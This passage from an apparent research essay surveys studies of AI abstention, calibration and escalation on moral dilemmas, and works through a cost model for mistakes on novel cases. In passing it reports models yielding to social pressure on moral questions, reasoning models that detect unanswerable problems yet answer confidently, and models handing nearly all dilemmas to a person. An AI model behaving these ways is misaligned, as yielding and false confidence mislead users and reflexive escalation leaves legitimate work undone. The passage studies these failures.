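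People have a similar weakness. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the old finding that human overconfidence grows as questions get harder, which makes feeling unsure less reliable as a warning.

Moral questions are harder to study because many have no agreed answer, so researchers often compare models' hesitation with people's instead. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models ambiguous dilemmas and found newer models more decisive than older ones. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People split between 30–70 and 70–30 on 60 per cent of these, while Claude 4.5 and GPT models were that evenly balanced on at most 20 per cent. However, the model figure comes from asking one model repeatedly, while the human figure measures disagreement between people, each of whom may have been quite sure of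 their answer.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by letting both people and models choose to toss a coin between two patients. The models rarely did. The researchers then trained four of them on 3,960 human decisions. These four tossed the coin more often, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed. Some of these misses were unavoidable, because two people can react differently to the same pair of patients and the models weren't told whose decision they were predicting.

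In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six other models faced dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. The models handed 68 to 100 per cent of these dilemmas to a person, and extra information made little difference. The study treats this as appropriate uncertainty, which is reasonable for these dilemmas, but a model that hands every dilemma to a person hasn't distinguished new ones from old ones. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast declined at most 0.2 per cent of the dilemmas that *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) put to them directly. How often a model abstains seems to depend heavily on which choices the researchers offer it.

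Confidence may also mean less on moral questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) put social pressure on models that were initially more than 90 per cent confident. Its measure of how much they gave way was 41.2 per cent on moral questions and 19.3 per cent on factual ones. The paper calls this analysis exploratory, and the difference could be due to chance.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that included ambiguous moral dilemmas, and counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed real uncertainty. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often wrote down doubts while working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can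 detect internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. Models therefore sometimes detect a reason to abstain, and developers might train them to act on it. The models tested are now old, but newer ones still have this problem.

The most useful design for testing whether an agent can tell that a case is new pairs each task with a near twin, so that the agent should act on one and abstain on the other. An agent that always acts or always abstains fails every pair. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 such pairs, though the tasks were not specifically moral. On average, the models were right on 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should abstain. No model got both tasks right in more than 60 per cent of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one better at abstaining than at acting. Models released since July may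 do better, but a similar test with moral dilemmas would still be worth building. One pair could be an ambulance on a call and the same ambulance on a lunch break.

### What missed cases cost

Rare cases can cause most of the harm. Suppose that 2 per cent of a system's cases are new, and that it decides 98 per cent of old cases correctly but only 50 per cent of new ones. If a mistake on a new case does 50 times as much harm as a mistake on an old one, new cases account for about 96 per cent of the harm.

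In 1,000 cases, the system makes 19.6 mistakes on the 980 old ones, with a loss of 1 each, and 10 mistakes on the 20 new ones, with a loss of 50 each. New cases therefore cause 500 of the total loss of 519.6, or about 96 per cent.

Now suppose the system catches 80 per cent of the new cases, and a person decides all of those correctly. The system misses the other four and gets two of them wrong. Those two mistakes add 100 to the total, which falls from 519.6 to 119.6. Removing every mistake on the old cases instead would have lowered the total by only 19.6.

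The result depends on how much worse a mistake on a new case is:

| Cost of a mistake on a new case | Total loss | Share from new cases | Loss if 80% are caught | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6 | 34% | 21.6 | 27% |
| 10 | 119.6 | 84% | 39.6 | 67% |
| 50 | 519.6 | 96% | 119.6 | 77% |
| 200 | 2,019.6 | 99% | 419.6 | 79% |

Mistakes on new cases cause more than half of the total harm once each does about twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A mistake on a new case might do far more harm than that in war, where nobody has prepared for the situation and every copy of the software may repeat the error. But it can also be trivial, as when the gatekeeper wrongly turns away a delivery robot and someone's lunch is late.

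The example makes the detector look better than a real one would in two ways. First, the four missed cases probably aren't typical, because new cases where a rule applies cleanly but gives the wrong answer are the hardest to catch. If the system got all four wrong, the loss would be 219.6. Second, a real detector also raises false alarms. If it flags 5 per cent of the old cases, the person receives 49 old cases along with 16 new ones. When a mistake on a new case adds 50 to the loss, referring the flagged cases is worthwhile as long as each referral adds less than about 6. When a mistake adds 1, each referral would have to add less than about 0.14.

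### What to do with a new case

An agent that recognises a new case can refuse to act, ask a person, follow the nearest rule, or reason from the rule's purpose.

Refusing is best when waiting does little harm and acting can't be undone, as when a drone's target is in doubt. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports Bonagiri and colleagues' finding that telling agents to quit when uncertain made them much safer and hardly less helpful. Refusing is worst when the harm is already under way. In a scenario from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), an agent has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a harmful spill.

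Asking a person works well if they know more than the agent, or if the decision is theirs to make, as when a robot childminder asks a parent about ice cream. It works worst when there is no time for an answer. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, describes the car industry's levels of automation. At level 3, a driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car has to cope even if the driver doesn't respond, so its designers need a plan that doesn't rely on one.

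The person may also be no better able to judge the case than the machine. A distant operator whose screen shows only "enemy convoy" can't tell that the convoy is surrendering. In the example above, if the person also got half of the caught cases wrong, the loss would stay at 519.6 and asking would only add a delay.

Following the nearest rule is fast and predictable. When traffic lights fail, a driver who treats the junction as unmarked does roughly what everyone expects. Following the nearest rule is worst when the new case only superficially resembles the old ones and the mistake is irreversible, as with the soldier steering the drone.

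Reasoning from a rule's purpose works well when the purpose is obvious and the results are easy to predict, as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles. It works worst when people dispute the purpose or when somebody gains by misleading the agent, such as a driver who wants a short cut and claims to have a patient in the back. It also works less well when the agent is rushed, because a hurried prediction may be no more reliable than the old rule.

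The agent can sometimes combine these responses. The ambulance driver can radio the park keeper while entering at walking pace, and stop if the keeper knows of a danger ahead. A drone can circle while its operator looks more closely. A car that is about to hit someone can do neither, so its designers have to choose a default response before they know what the case will be.
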